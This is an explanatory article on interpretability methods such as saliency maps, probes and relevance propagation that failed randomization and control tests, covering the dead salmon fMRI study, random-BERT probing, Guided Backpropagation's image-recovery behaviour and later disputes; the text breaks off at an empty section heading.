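# Interpretability methods that failed randomization and control tests, and what the failures share

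## What randomization and control tests check

Interpretability research tries to find out what a neural network has learned and how it reaches its outputs. Its methods produce descriptions of a network, such as a picture marking the pixels that mattered to an output or a sentence describing an internal state. Since 2018, researchers have tested many of these methods on cases where there was nothing to find, such as an untrained network. Several widely used methods gave nearly the same results in those cases as on trained networks.

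A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in an image or a sentence as numbers and passes them through a series of layers to produce a prediction. Each layer uses its weights to combine the numbers from the layer before. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. Training runs the network on many examples, measures the error of each prediction, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Whatever the network has learned from data is therefore stored in its weights. The architecture, meaning the number of layers and how they connect, is set before training begins.

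A layer's activations are the numbers it computes for a given input. BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, represents each word or word fragment as a vector of 768 activations at every layer. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) uses one such vector from the final layer to represent a whole sentence. The vector doesn't show what any of its numbers mean, and interpretability methods are attempts to work that out.

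*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes the aim of interpretability as explaining what an internal state means in a way that someone can verify. Its example comes from work on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and an internal feature associated with "Texas" became active before the answer "Austin". To test the hypothesis that the model had used this feature to reach its answer, the researchers suppressed it and put one for California in its place, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the hypothesis had been wrong, the swap would probably have shown it. Experiments like this take a lot of human work for every prompt, and many interpretability methods came into use because they passed an easier check, which was whether the output looked right.

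### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect the model's reasoning process. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge relies on reasons that had no part in the prediction, which may be worse than having no explanation.

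Human approval cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a person who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better human performance with explanations doesn't settle it either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight would misrepresent which words the model used.

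Jacovi and Goldberg also object to researchers in their field declaring a method unfaithful because of one counterexample. Any explanation simplifies, so every method will fail on some input, and they would rather measure how faithful a method is, and where. The objection has less force against randomization tests, because these already measure degree. They remove what the method is supposed to detect and measure how much of the result remains, rather than searching for an input on which the method fails.

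### The logic of the test

Nobody knows the correct explanation of a large trained network, so researchers can't check a method's output against it. They can instead build a case where they know there is nothing to find. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) took this idea from statistical randomization tests, which compare a real experiment with an artificially randomized one. If a method's output stays the same when the learned content is removed, the output is not evidence about that content.

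Bayes's rule makes the reasoning exact. Let L be the hypothesis that the network has learned some property, and E the output that a method returns. Seeing E multiplies the odds in favour of L by the ratio

P(E given L) / P(E given not L).

The randomization test estimates the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the method returns E for a network that has learned nothing. A study that runs the method only on the trained network cannot estimate this. If the method returns E just as often for both networks, the ratio is 1 and E does not change the odds, however persuasive it looks.

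Adebayo and colleagues illustrate sensitivity to weights with a small model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. One common explanation of a model is its gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with each input. Here the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation. A method that returned the input (x₁, x₂) would give the same explanation for every choice of weights, so a user could learn nothing about the weights from it.

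The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) treats passing the test as a necessary condition. A method can pass without being faithful. For example, a procedure that scrambled the weights into meaningless noise would pass easily, because its output would change with every new network. Failing the test counts against particular uses of a method. Adebayo and colleagues reject a method for a task when the method ignores something the task depends on. Debugging depends on the weights, so a method that ignores them is no help in debugging, though it may still carry information about the architecture or the input.

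There are several ways to build the case in which nothing should turn up, the null model:

- Random weights. The researcher runs the method on a network of the same architecture whose weights came from a random number generator, and sees whether it still highlights the bird in a photograph.
- Shuffled training labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses: an explanation that does not change after the shuffle explained nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.
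- A control task with arbitrary labels. Every word in the vocabulary gets a random category, so that "cat" is always a 7 and "run" always a 3, and a probe (a small classifier trained on the network's activations) has to predict the category.
- Random parts inside the method. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that rebuild activations from a few active units, with versions in which one half stays frozen at random values.
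- Withheld internals. A language model that normally describes another model's activations in words receives only the text that the other model read, and the researcher compares the two sets of descriptions.

These tests check different things, so a method can pass one and fail another. Randomizing the weights removes everything the network learned. Training on shuffled labels produces a network that has learned only by memorizing. The networks that Adebayo and colleagues trained this way reached more than 95% accuracy on their training sets but did no better than chance on new images. A control task leaves the trained network unchanged and measures how much a probe can learn on its own.

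### The dead salmon

The best-known control test of this sort comes from brain imaging. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to identify what emotion each person was feeling.

The scanner divides the volume it images into small cubes, called voxels, and records a signal from each one over time. Bennett and colleagues tested whether each voxel's signal differed between the periods with photographs and the periods of rest. They counted a voxel as active if a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times (p < 0.001), and they ignored clusters of fewer than three voxels. This threshold was standard at the time, but the minimum cluster size was lower than usual because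 a salmon's brain is small relative to a voxel. Of the 8,064 voxels searched, 16 met this criterion for activity, several of them in a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

The error lies in the number of tests. A threshold of 0.001 lets through one false positive per thousand tests on average, and this analysis ran 8,064 of them:

8,064 × 0.001 ≈ 8 false positives expected.

If the voxels were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁶⁴, or about 99.97%. A full scan of 130,000 voxels would produce about 130 false positives. The salmon's 16 is twice the expected 8, but neighbouring voxels are far from independent. Their signals are already correlated, and the smoothing in standard processing increases the correlation, so false positives tend to cluster and their number varies more from scan to scan.

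The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false positive at 5%, each voxel would have to reach 0.05 / 8,064, or about p < 0.000006. Bonferroni is too strict for smoothed images, so Bennett and colleagues used two other corrections. One limits the probability of any false positive across the whole scan, and the other limits the expected share of false positives among the voxels that pass. Neither left any active voxels, even when they relaxed the limit to 25%.

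Every major software package for brain imaging already offered such corrections. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues found that 193 of 260 relevant articles in *NeuroImage* in 2008 used them, as did 9 of 42 researchers at one conference poster session. The salmon study won an Ig Nobel Prize, and *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, a post on Scientific American's blog network, credited it with changing how the field thinks about correction.

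### A randomly initialized BERT

In December 2025 Méloux and colleagues, in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, produced a counterpart for language models. They took a BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it. At each layer they averaged each sentence's token vectors into one vector. Then they looked for sentiment, whether the review was positive or negative, in two ways.

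One analysis used principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most from sentence to sentence. For every component at every layer, Méloux and colleagues computed the correlation with the sentiment label and marked those with p < 0.05. Some components passed, which made the random network appear to have units that tracked sentiment. They deliberately repeated the salmon study's error by not correcting for multiple comparisons, and they do not expect the correlations to survive a correction. At that threshold, about one test in twenty passes by chance. An analyst who checked 50 components in each of 12 layers would run 600 tests and could expect about 30 "sentiment components" from noise alone.

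The other analysis trained a probe to predict sentiment from a layer's activations. The probe did better than chance on sentences it hadn't been trained on. Luck is a poor explanation for this result, because the random network's activations do contain information the probe can use.

To see where the signal comes from, take the vectors that enter the first layer. A random BERT assigns every word a random vector e(w), but it assigns the same word the same vector each time. Leaving aside word order, the average for a sentence of n words is

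h = (e(w₁) + … + e(wₙ)) / n,

and a linear probe with weights u computes u·h, which is the average of the scores u·e(w) over the words. Training the probe on labelled reviews pushes the score of "wonderful" up and that of "awful" down. Random vectors in 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the probe can adjust the scores of many words almost separately. It ends up as a list of words with points for and against. All of its knowledge of sentiment came from the labels on the reviews, and the network contributed only a consistent code for the words.

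The layers above mix these vectors, but random mixing does not necessarily destroy information. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a strong version of this for decoder-only transformers, in which each word draws only on the words before it. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their final activations is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, where randomly drawn weights have probability zero of landing. They rule out the first possibility by constructing one setting of the weights at which the distance is not zero. Different prompts therefore give different activations with probability one when the weights are random, and they show that training preserves this property. The theorem does not cover BERT,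 in which each word also draws on the words after it, but the probe can succeed with much less than a perfect record of the input.

Random image networks behave similarly. Mucsányi and colleagues cite a case in which a trained linear layer on top of a random convolutional network, the usual design for images, reached 4% accuracy on ImageNet-1K, where guessing among the 1,000 categories would give 0.1%. They conclude that it would be too strict to require an explanation of an untrained network to contain no information. The fair requirement is that the result for the trained network clearly exceed the result for the random one.

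### Comparing with the random network

Méloux and colleagues turn that demand into a statistical test. The analyst runs the whole method on the trained network and on B randomized copies, and counts how many copies score at least as well. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of such copies) / (B + 1).

With 20 randomized copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05, so a trained network passes at the usual threshold only if it scores better than every copy.

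Méloux and colleagues applied the test to sentiment again, now with 1,000 sentences. Probes on the pretrained BERT beat random guessing by wide margins at every layer. No layer differed significantly from the random networks, although the gap widened towards the later layers. Compared only with guessing, these results would have looked like strong evidence that BERT represents sentiment throughout. Some findings do pass the test. When the probes had to predict parts of speech, the middle layers of the trained network stayed significantly above the random ones, though by a much smaller margin than a comparison with guessing suggested. They see a deeper problem behind such cases, which is that many incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well.

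How much to randomize depends on the claim. For a claim about where in a network some knowledge arises, a completely random network is too weak a baseline. Méloux and colleagues probed Pythia-160m, a small open language model, for the latitude and longitude of places from their names. For their baseline, they kept the trained word vectors and randomized only the layers above. The word vectors alone accounted for about 12% of the variation in location, far more than guessing would. The trained network did clearly better than this baseline only in the final layers, and that difference is the part of the result attributable to the trained layers.

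## Saliency maps: the 2018 randomization tests

A saliency map is an image that scores each pixel of a network's input by its supposed importance to the output. By 2018 researchers had proposed many ways of making these maps, and they often judged a new method by how good its maps looked. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the maps depended on what the network had learned. Most of the learned weights made little difference to some of the sharpest-looking maps.

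### How the methods work

Each method takes an image x and a network that computes a score S for every class, such as "tabby cat" or "panda". The user picks a class, usually the one with the highest score, and the method explains that class's score.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the gradient of the score at each pixel:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x.

Near any given image, the network behaves roughly like a linear model, and the gradient gives that model's weights. For a colour image, the gradient has three values per pixel, one for each colour channel, so Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value of the three.

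Gradient times input multiplies each entry by the pixel's own value:

E(x) = x ⊙ ∂S/∂x,

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. In a linear model S = w·x, this gives wᵢxᵢ, which is exactly what pixel i adds to the score.

Both maps can miss a pixel that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU, a standard component of image networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. As x rises from 0 to 1, f also rises from 0 to 1, and after that it stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore 0, although x is the only reason the output is 1. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′, usually a black image, to the input. It then multiplies the average by the difference between the two:

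IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average gradient is 1/2, and 2 × 1/2 = 1, so x gets full credit for the output.

The scores in an Integrated Gradients map always add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues defended the method with mathematical properties such as this because they couldn't think of an experiment that would distinguish a fault in the method from a fault in the network. But completeness also holds for a network with random weights, so two very different networks can still have similar maps.

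Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, worked with a deep layer rather than with pixels. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, and the responses of filter k form a grid Aᵏ, called a feature map. Grad-CAM weights each feature map of the last convolutional layer by its average gradient and adds them up:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ),

where Z is the number of positions in the grid. The grid is coarse (14 × 14 in VGG-16, a common image network), so stretching it over the photograph gives a blurry patch. To add detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the patch pixel by pixel with a sharper map from another method, Guided Backpropagation, and called the product Guided Grad-CAM.

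### The Guided Backpropagation rule

Backpropagation computes a gradient by starting at the class score and working back towards the image, one layer at a time. Each ReLU unit receives a signal R from the layer above, which measures how much the unit's output affects the score. Ordinary backpropagation passes the signal down if the unit was active, meaning that its input y was positive, and blocks it otherwise. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced Guided Backpropagation, which also blocks negative signals:

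signal passed down = R if y > 0 and R > 0, and 0 otherwise.

The purpose was to leave out units that lower the activity being explained. The resulting pictures were much sharper than plain gradient maps.

A tiny network is enough to see what the rule does. Suppose there are two input pixels, x₁ and x₂, three hidden ReLU units and one class score, S = h₁ − 2h₂ + 3h₃. For the input (2, 1), the units pass down these signals:

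| Hidden unit | Activation | Signal from S | Gradient | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) | 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| h₃ = ReLU(x₂ − 2x₁) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Both methods then multiply each remaining signal by the unit's input weights and add the results. The gradient is 1 × (1, 2) − 2 × (2, −1) = (−3, 4), so brightening the first pixel would lower the score. Guided Backpropagation returns 1 × (1, 2) = (1, 2), which makes the first pixel look like evidence for the class.

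Suppose we replace the output weights with new random ones, so that S = 4h₁ − h₂ − 2h₃. The gradient changes to (2, 9), but Guided Backpropagation gives (4, 8), four times the old map. Since software rescales saliency maps for display, the user would see the same picture. In a network this small, another random draw could easily change the picture, for example by making the weight on h₂ positive. With hundreds of units, the differences tend to average out.

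Selvaraju and colleagues had already noticed a sign of this in 2016. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Guided Backpropagation produced nearly the same map for the "cat" class as for the "dog" class.

### The experiments

Adebayo and colleagues ran their main experiment on Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. Its top five predictions included the correct class 93.9% of the time. In a procedure they called cascading randomization, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers one block at a time, starting at the output and working back towards the image. They recomputed every map after each of the 17 steps. In a companion experiment, they randomized a single layer and left the others trained, to see how much the maps depended on that layer alone.

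"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" repeated the tests on smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). On MNIST, the convolutional network reached 99.2% accuracy and a network without convolutions reached 98.7%. The random weights mostly came from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

To compare maps they used four measures:

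- Spearman rank correlation of the absolute scores, which asks whether the same pixels count as important.
- Spearman rank correlation of the signed scores, which also asks whether those pixels count for or against the class.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows.
- The correlation between the two maps' histograms of gradients, which summarize the directions of edges in each part of a picture.

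To check the measures themselves, Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise. All four average scores were within 0.002 of zero, so a clearly positive score means that two maps have something in common.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Their maps changed drastically as soon as the top layer was randomized and did not recover at later steps. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed. Adebayo and colleagues corrected a bug in the code in 2020 that had kept these two methods' maps from changing at all, even when the early layers were randomized. Even without the bug, the maps were insensitive to the later layers.

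With Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, a viewer could still make out the object in the photograph after many blocks were randomized, and the absolute rank correlation stayed high. The signed rank correlation, however, fell almost to zero once the top layers were random. The maps still marked roughly the same pixels, but the signs indicating whether each pixel raised or lowered the score became arbitrary, a change that a viewer would miss by looking only at the map's brightness.

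Training the smaller networks on shuffled labels, which they could only memorize, led to similar results. The gradient maps changed substantially. In the maps from gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the signs changed but the outline of the digit remained. One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers was not fully convinced by this version of the test, because the features that help a network memorize an image could be the same ones that help classify it.

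### Why multiplying by the input keeps its outline

Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the image, so the map is zero wherever a pixel is zero, whatever the network computes. To isolate this effect, Adebayo and colleagues left out the network and multiplied an image x elementwise by two random vectors, u and v. On MNIST, the products x ⊙ u and x ⊙ v looked alike because the shape of the digit dominated the noise.

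A short calculation shows why the absolute scores agree while the signed ones don't. Suppose the entries of u and v are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. For every pixel that isn't zero,

log|xᵢuᵢ| = log|xᵢ| + log|uᵢ|,

and the same holds for v. The two maps share the term log|xᵢ|. If V is the variance of that term across the image, the correlation between the log magnitudes of the maps is

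V / (V + π²/8),

where π²/8 ≈ 1.23 is the variance of log|uᵢ|. An image with V = 1 gives a correlation of 0.45, and one with V = 4 gives 0.76, with no network involved. The signs come only from x and the random numbers. Since u and v are independent with mean zero, the expected correlation of the signed scores is exactly zero.

The reviewer who doubted label shuffling also thought that MNIST exaggerated the effect, because most of each image is black. The reviewer thought the underlying problem was that these methods treat the value zero as special. That makes some sense for MNIST, where zero means no ink, but in a photograph a black pixel is no less informative than a grey one.

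Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, tested the explanation by comparing ordinary Integrated Gradients with a version that leaves out the multiplication by x − x′. Under cascading randomization of an Inception network, the maps made without the multiplication looked random from the third layer on, and their SSIM with the original map was almost half that of the ordinary version. On MNIST with shuffled labels, the ordinary maps still showed the digit, while the maps made without the multiplication contained almost none of its structure.

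Multiplying by the input did little harm for text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues trained a BERT model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then randomized it in the same way. Both versions of Integrated Gradients produced word scores that bore little resemblance to the originals. Each word's score was the sum of the scores for all the entries in its vector, so positive and negative scores largely cancelled out, along with the pattern that came from the input. The failure on photographs therefore comes partly from how people display the scores, since an image map shows every pixel separately and viewers can see the outline.

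### Edges

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps that failed with the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model or training data. The two looked strikingly similar. The researchers also blacked out everything in a photograph except its edges and computed the maps again. The Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps looked much the same as before. Adebayo and colleagues warned that confirmation bias can easily lead a person who sees the outline of a bird next to the label "bird" to assume the network relied on the outline.

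They also worked out a case in which a network with a single random filter produces edges. The network applies one 3 × 3 filter w to a grey image, passes the responses through a ReLU, and adds them all up. Let a be 1 at positions where the filter's response is positive and 0 elsewhere. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is then

∂S/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ, with k and l each running over −1, 0 and 1.

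In this formula, the gradient depends only on which of the nine positions around the pixel are active, so it can take at most 2⁹ = 512 values. The formula has no term for the pixel's brightness. The gradient is constant in areas of even brightness, where all nine positions have the same state, and changes at edges, where some are active and others aren't.

The same thing happens in one dimension. Take a row of pixels with brightness 5, 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, which continues evenly at both ends, and a filter that computes −1 times the left neighbour, plus 0.5 times the pixel, plus 1 times the right neighbour. In the even stretches, the response is half the brightness, so the filter is active. At the last 5 the response is −5 + 2.5 + 1 = −1.5, and at the first 1 it is −3.5, so the ReLU turns both off. Adding up each pixel's effect on the active positions gives a gradient of

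0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5.

The map is flat except around the step in brightness. A different filter would give different numbers but generally mark the same place.

Another reviewer called this analysis "hand wavy". The reviewer who had questioned the label test pointed out that a network with one convolutional layer does little more than detect edges. An explanation that shows edges may be correct for such a network. The derivation also applies to the plain gradient, which passed the randomization test on Inception v3, so it can't by itself explain why the gradient and Guided Backpropagation differed. Adebayo and colleagues only suggested that a similar principle might hold for deeper networks.

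### Guided Backpropagation as image recovery

A few months earlier, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) had explained Guided Backpropagation more fully in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They proved that in a convolutional network with random weights, the method approximately returns the input image, whichever class the user selects.

Their basic case has one convolutional layer with N random filters, a ReLU, and a layer of random weights that produces the class scores. Consider a small patch y of the image. Working backwards, each filter w contributes a copy of itself to the map, multiplied by its output weight, provided that it was active on the patch. A filter is active when w·y > 0, which means that it points less than 90° away from the patch. If the entries of w come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation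 c, then

E[w × 1(w·y > 0)] = (c / √(2π)) × y/|y|,

where 1(…) equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The parts of the active filters that point sideways cancel out on average, and what remains points in the direction of the patch itself.

Whether this average cancels out depends on the output weights. Guided Backpropagation keeps only the positive ones, whose mean contribution is also c/√(2π), so the filters add up to a copy of the patch. Doing this for every patch reconstructs the image. The plain gradient uses both positive and negative output weights, in equal measure. Their mean is zero, so the copies cancel and the map is noise, as it should be for a network that has learned nothing.

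The number of filters this requires grows with the size of the patch. Nie and colleagues estimated that, for 3 × 3 × 3 filters, at most on the order of a thousand are needed to bring the error below 0.1. Small filters are therefore part of the reason the pictures look so good. When Nie and colleagues gave a random network full connections instead of small filters, Guided Backpropagation produced noise. Even with 70,000 hidden units and an image reduced to 64 × 64, the fully connected network gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

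Trained weights are not random, so the theorem doesn't carry over directly. Nie and colleagues argue that a trained network returns part of the image. Filters in its first layer typically respond to edges, so patches without edges activate nothing and drop out of the map. Later convolutional layers remove more. They tested this on VGG-16 by loading trained weights up to a certain layer and leaving the layers above random. As they loaded more convolutional layers, more of the background disappeared. Once all the convolutional layers had trained weights, also loading trained weights into the final layers, which turn visual features into class scores, made almost no difference.

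In another experiment, they added a tiny perturbation to a photograph of a panda, which made VGG-16 classify it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the Guided Backpropagation map stayed nearly the same, even though it was now supposed to explain a different answer.

### Why other backpropagation rules ignore later layers

Guided Backpropagation was not alone. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, ran the randomization test on a wider group of methods that change the rules of backpropagation, and all but one failed. Many of these send a quantity called relevance back through the network in place of the gradient. Under a common version, the z⁺-rule, each unit divides its relevance among the units below it in proportion to their positive contributions. If unit i has activation hᵢ and connects to unit j above it with weight wⱼᵢ, its share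 is

Zᵢⱼ = max(wⱼᵢhᵢ, 0) / Σₖ max(wⱼₖhₖ, 0).

A saliency map is then a product Z₁Z₂…Zₙv, where the matrices Zᵢ have no negative entries and the vector v selects the class. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, whose columns all point in the same direction. This matrix can be written as cγᵀ, and multiplying it by v gives the vector c times the number γᵀv. The choice of class affects only that number, which rescaling for display removes.

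For a small example, let every layer use the matrix

Z = (0.7 0.4 / 0.3 0.6),

with rows separated by the slash. An explanation for "cat" starts from (1, 0) and one for "dog" from (0, 1). After one layer they are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6), which are easy to tell apart. Each further layer shrinks the gap to 30% of its size. After four layers, they are (0.575, 0.425) and (0.567, 0.433), and after eight they differ by less than 0.0001. Sixt and colleagues picture the columns as the edges of a cone that narrows at every layer. The layers nearest the output, which decide the class, lose their influence on the map.

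The theorem covers Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backpropagation and one form of layer-wise relevance propagation. Guided Backpropagation fails for a different reason, because it sets negative signals to zero during the backward pass. Sixt and colleagues rely on Nie's analysis for that case. For PatternAttribution, they could show the collapse only by experiment.

They measured the effect on VGG-16 and the deeper ResNet-50, using 200 images. They first compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class. The methods that collapse produced nearly identical maps, with a structural similarity (SSIM) very close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods. In a second test, they propagated two random relevance vectors back to the image. For almost every modified method, the two vectors ended up pointing in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity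 of at least 0.99.

The exception was DeepLIFT, which tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets them affect each other at every layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT failed too. This is good evidence that discarding negative contributions causes the failure, because they changed only one component of a working method and predicted the result beforehand.

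They also suggest two reasons why few people had noticed. When a map looked unreasonable, users could easily blame the network rather than the method. Standard image collections also mostly show one object per picture, so users rarely had reason to request maps for two classes and see that the maps were the same.

### Later tests

Researchers still use cascading randomization to check new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to HiT, an image classifier with a built-in saliency map, and reports low rank correlation between the maps before and after randomization. The paper concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but the test cannot establish this, because passing it is necessary but not sufficient for a map to be faithful. Researchers also dispute how far the 2018 results generalize, since Guided Backpropagation passes the modified tests in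 *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021).

Results on medical images only partly match those on photographs. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) randomized the weights of an Inception v3 trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM maps degraded strongly, as they had in 2018, but plain gradient maps did not degrade significantly.

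*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) then tested eight methods on two sets of chest X-rays. A method passed if its map for the random network differed from its original map at least as much as maps of two different X-rays typically did. Five methods failed on images of collapsed lungs and two on images of pneumonia. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM passed on both once every layer was random. This fits the theory that their maps depend on the early layers and ignore the late ones.

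Arun and colleagues also included a control. They averaged all the regions that experts had marked in the training and validation images and used this one fixed mask as the answer for every new patient, without using the network or the patient's X-ray. On the pneumonia images, the fixed mask located the disease better than seven of the eight saliency methods.

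## Disputes over the saliency test

### The 2020 correction

The bug in the original code made Guided Backpropagation look completely insensitive to the weights. Adebayo and colleagues narrowed the claim in the third version of the paper and explained the change in a note in their code repository. Randomizing the lower layers, those nearest the image, distorts the map, but randomizing only the higher layers still makes no difference.

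Even when every weight is random, the map closely resembles the input image, as Nie's theorem predicts. Adebayo and colleagues therefore kept their conclusions. The higher layers distinguish between classes, so a map that doesn't depend on them can't show why the network's output was "bird" rather than "cat". The revised paper keeps some of the older wording, including a caption that describes the maps from a trained and an untrained network for bone X-rays as "virtually indistinguishable". The narrower claim in the repository is more reliable.

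### Signs, zeros and the input multiplier

The dispute began before the main paper came out. In the workshop paper *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had reported that trained and random networks produce similar maps, both to the eye and by rank correlation. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in *A Note about*, defending Integrated Gradients, which they had helped invent. They attributed the similarity to two choices in the analysis.

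One was to count black pixels. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero, and nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. Any two maps of the same digit share those zeros, whatever the networks have learned. Suppose a fraction z of the pixels are zero in both maps and the remaining scores are positive and unrelated. The split between zero and non-zero pixels contributes z(1 − z)/4 to the variance of the ranks, and the unrelated scores contribute (1 − z)³/12. The expected rank correlation is the first term's share of the total:

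3z / (3z + (1 − z)²).

This is 0.86 for z = 0.5 and 0.98 for z = 0.8. The near-perfect correlations in the workshop paper could therefore arise without any similarity in the nonzero scores.

The other choice was to take absolute values. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the average correlation over 50 MNIST images fell to zero as they randomized the network. When they took absolute values but left out the black pixels, it dropped sharply after the output layer and then levelled off at about 0.4. They got a similar value without a network. Multiplying each image by two random vectors gave an average correlation of 0.424.

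Sundararajan and Taly tested only Integrated Gradients on MNIST, and they did not claim to have shown that its maps are trustworthy. The later paper by Adebayo and colleagues also reported signed correlations, which fell sharply as well. The remaining dispute was about how to display the scores. Sundararajan and Taly recommended showing positive and negative scores separately, but they agreed that people look at the images rather than the numbers and that a careless display can lose information.

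The input multiplier explains much of the rest. Kokhlikyan and colleagues tested eight methods without multiplying by the input. Every method that used ordinary gradients responded to randomization, and so did DeepLIFT. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM still failed, which suggests that their backward rule, rather than the multiplier, causes their failure.

### Dependence on the task

An MNIST image contains only a digit. A random network's map may highlight the digit because there is nothing else to highlight, and a trained network's map should highlight it too. Yona and Greenfeld argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that we then can't judge the method by the similarity of the two maps. In causal inference terms, the task is a confounder because it influences both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher uses to compare the maps.

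Their remedy is to consider several tasks. Write S(x; M) for the map of image x under network M, Mₜ for a network trained on task t, and M′ for a random one. The effect of training on the map is then

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × P(t given x).

The 2018 test is the special case with only natural tasks. Yona and Greenfeld added artificial ones, in which they knew what the network had to look at:

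- They deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to say which images were incomplete. Its Guided Backpropagation maps of complete digits differed clearly from those of a random network.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy, and each network's maps highlighted the object it had to classify.
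- They placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, with only one of them determining the label. A fine-tuned ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy. Its maps marked the relevant photograph, whereas a random network's maps marked both.

The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation did equally well on these tasks. This refutes the claim that Guided Backpropagation maps contain nothing the network learned, a claim Adebayo and colleagues had also withdrawn. It does not rule out that the maps are insensitive to the higher layers, because Yona and Greenfeld did not randomize layer by layer. They compared whole networks, whose lower layers had also learned different things. A network trained not to respond to baboons can filter them out long before the final layer, and the map would show this even if it did not depend on the higher layers.

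A more demanding test would compare one network's maps for two classes in the same image, such as a photograph of a cat and a dog. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a method must depend on the model it explains. But they object that most methods may meet this condition when the tasks are suitable, in which case it can't help anyone choose between them.

### Noisy maps and half-random networks

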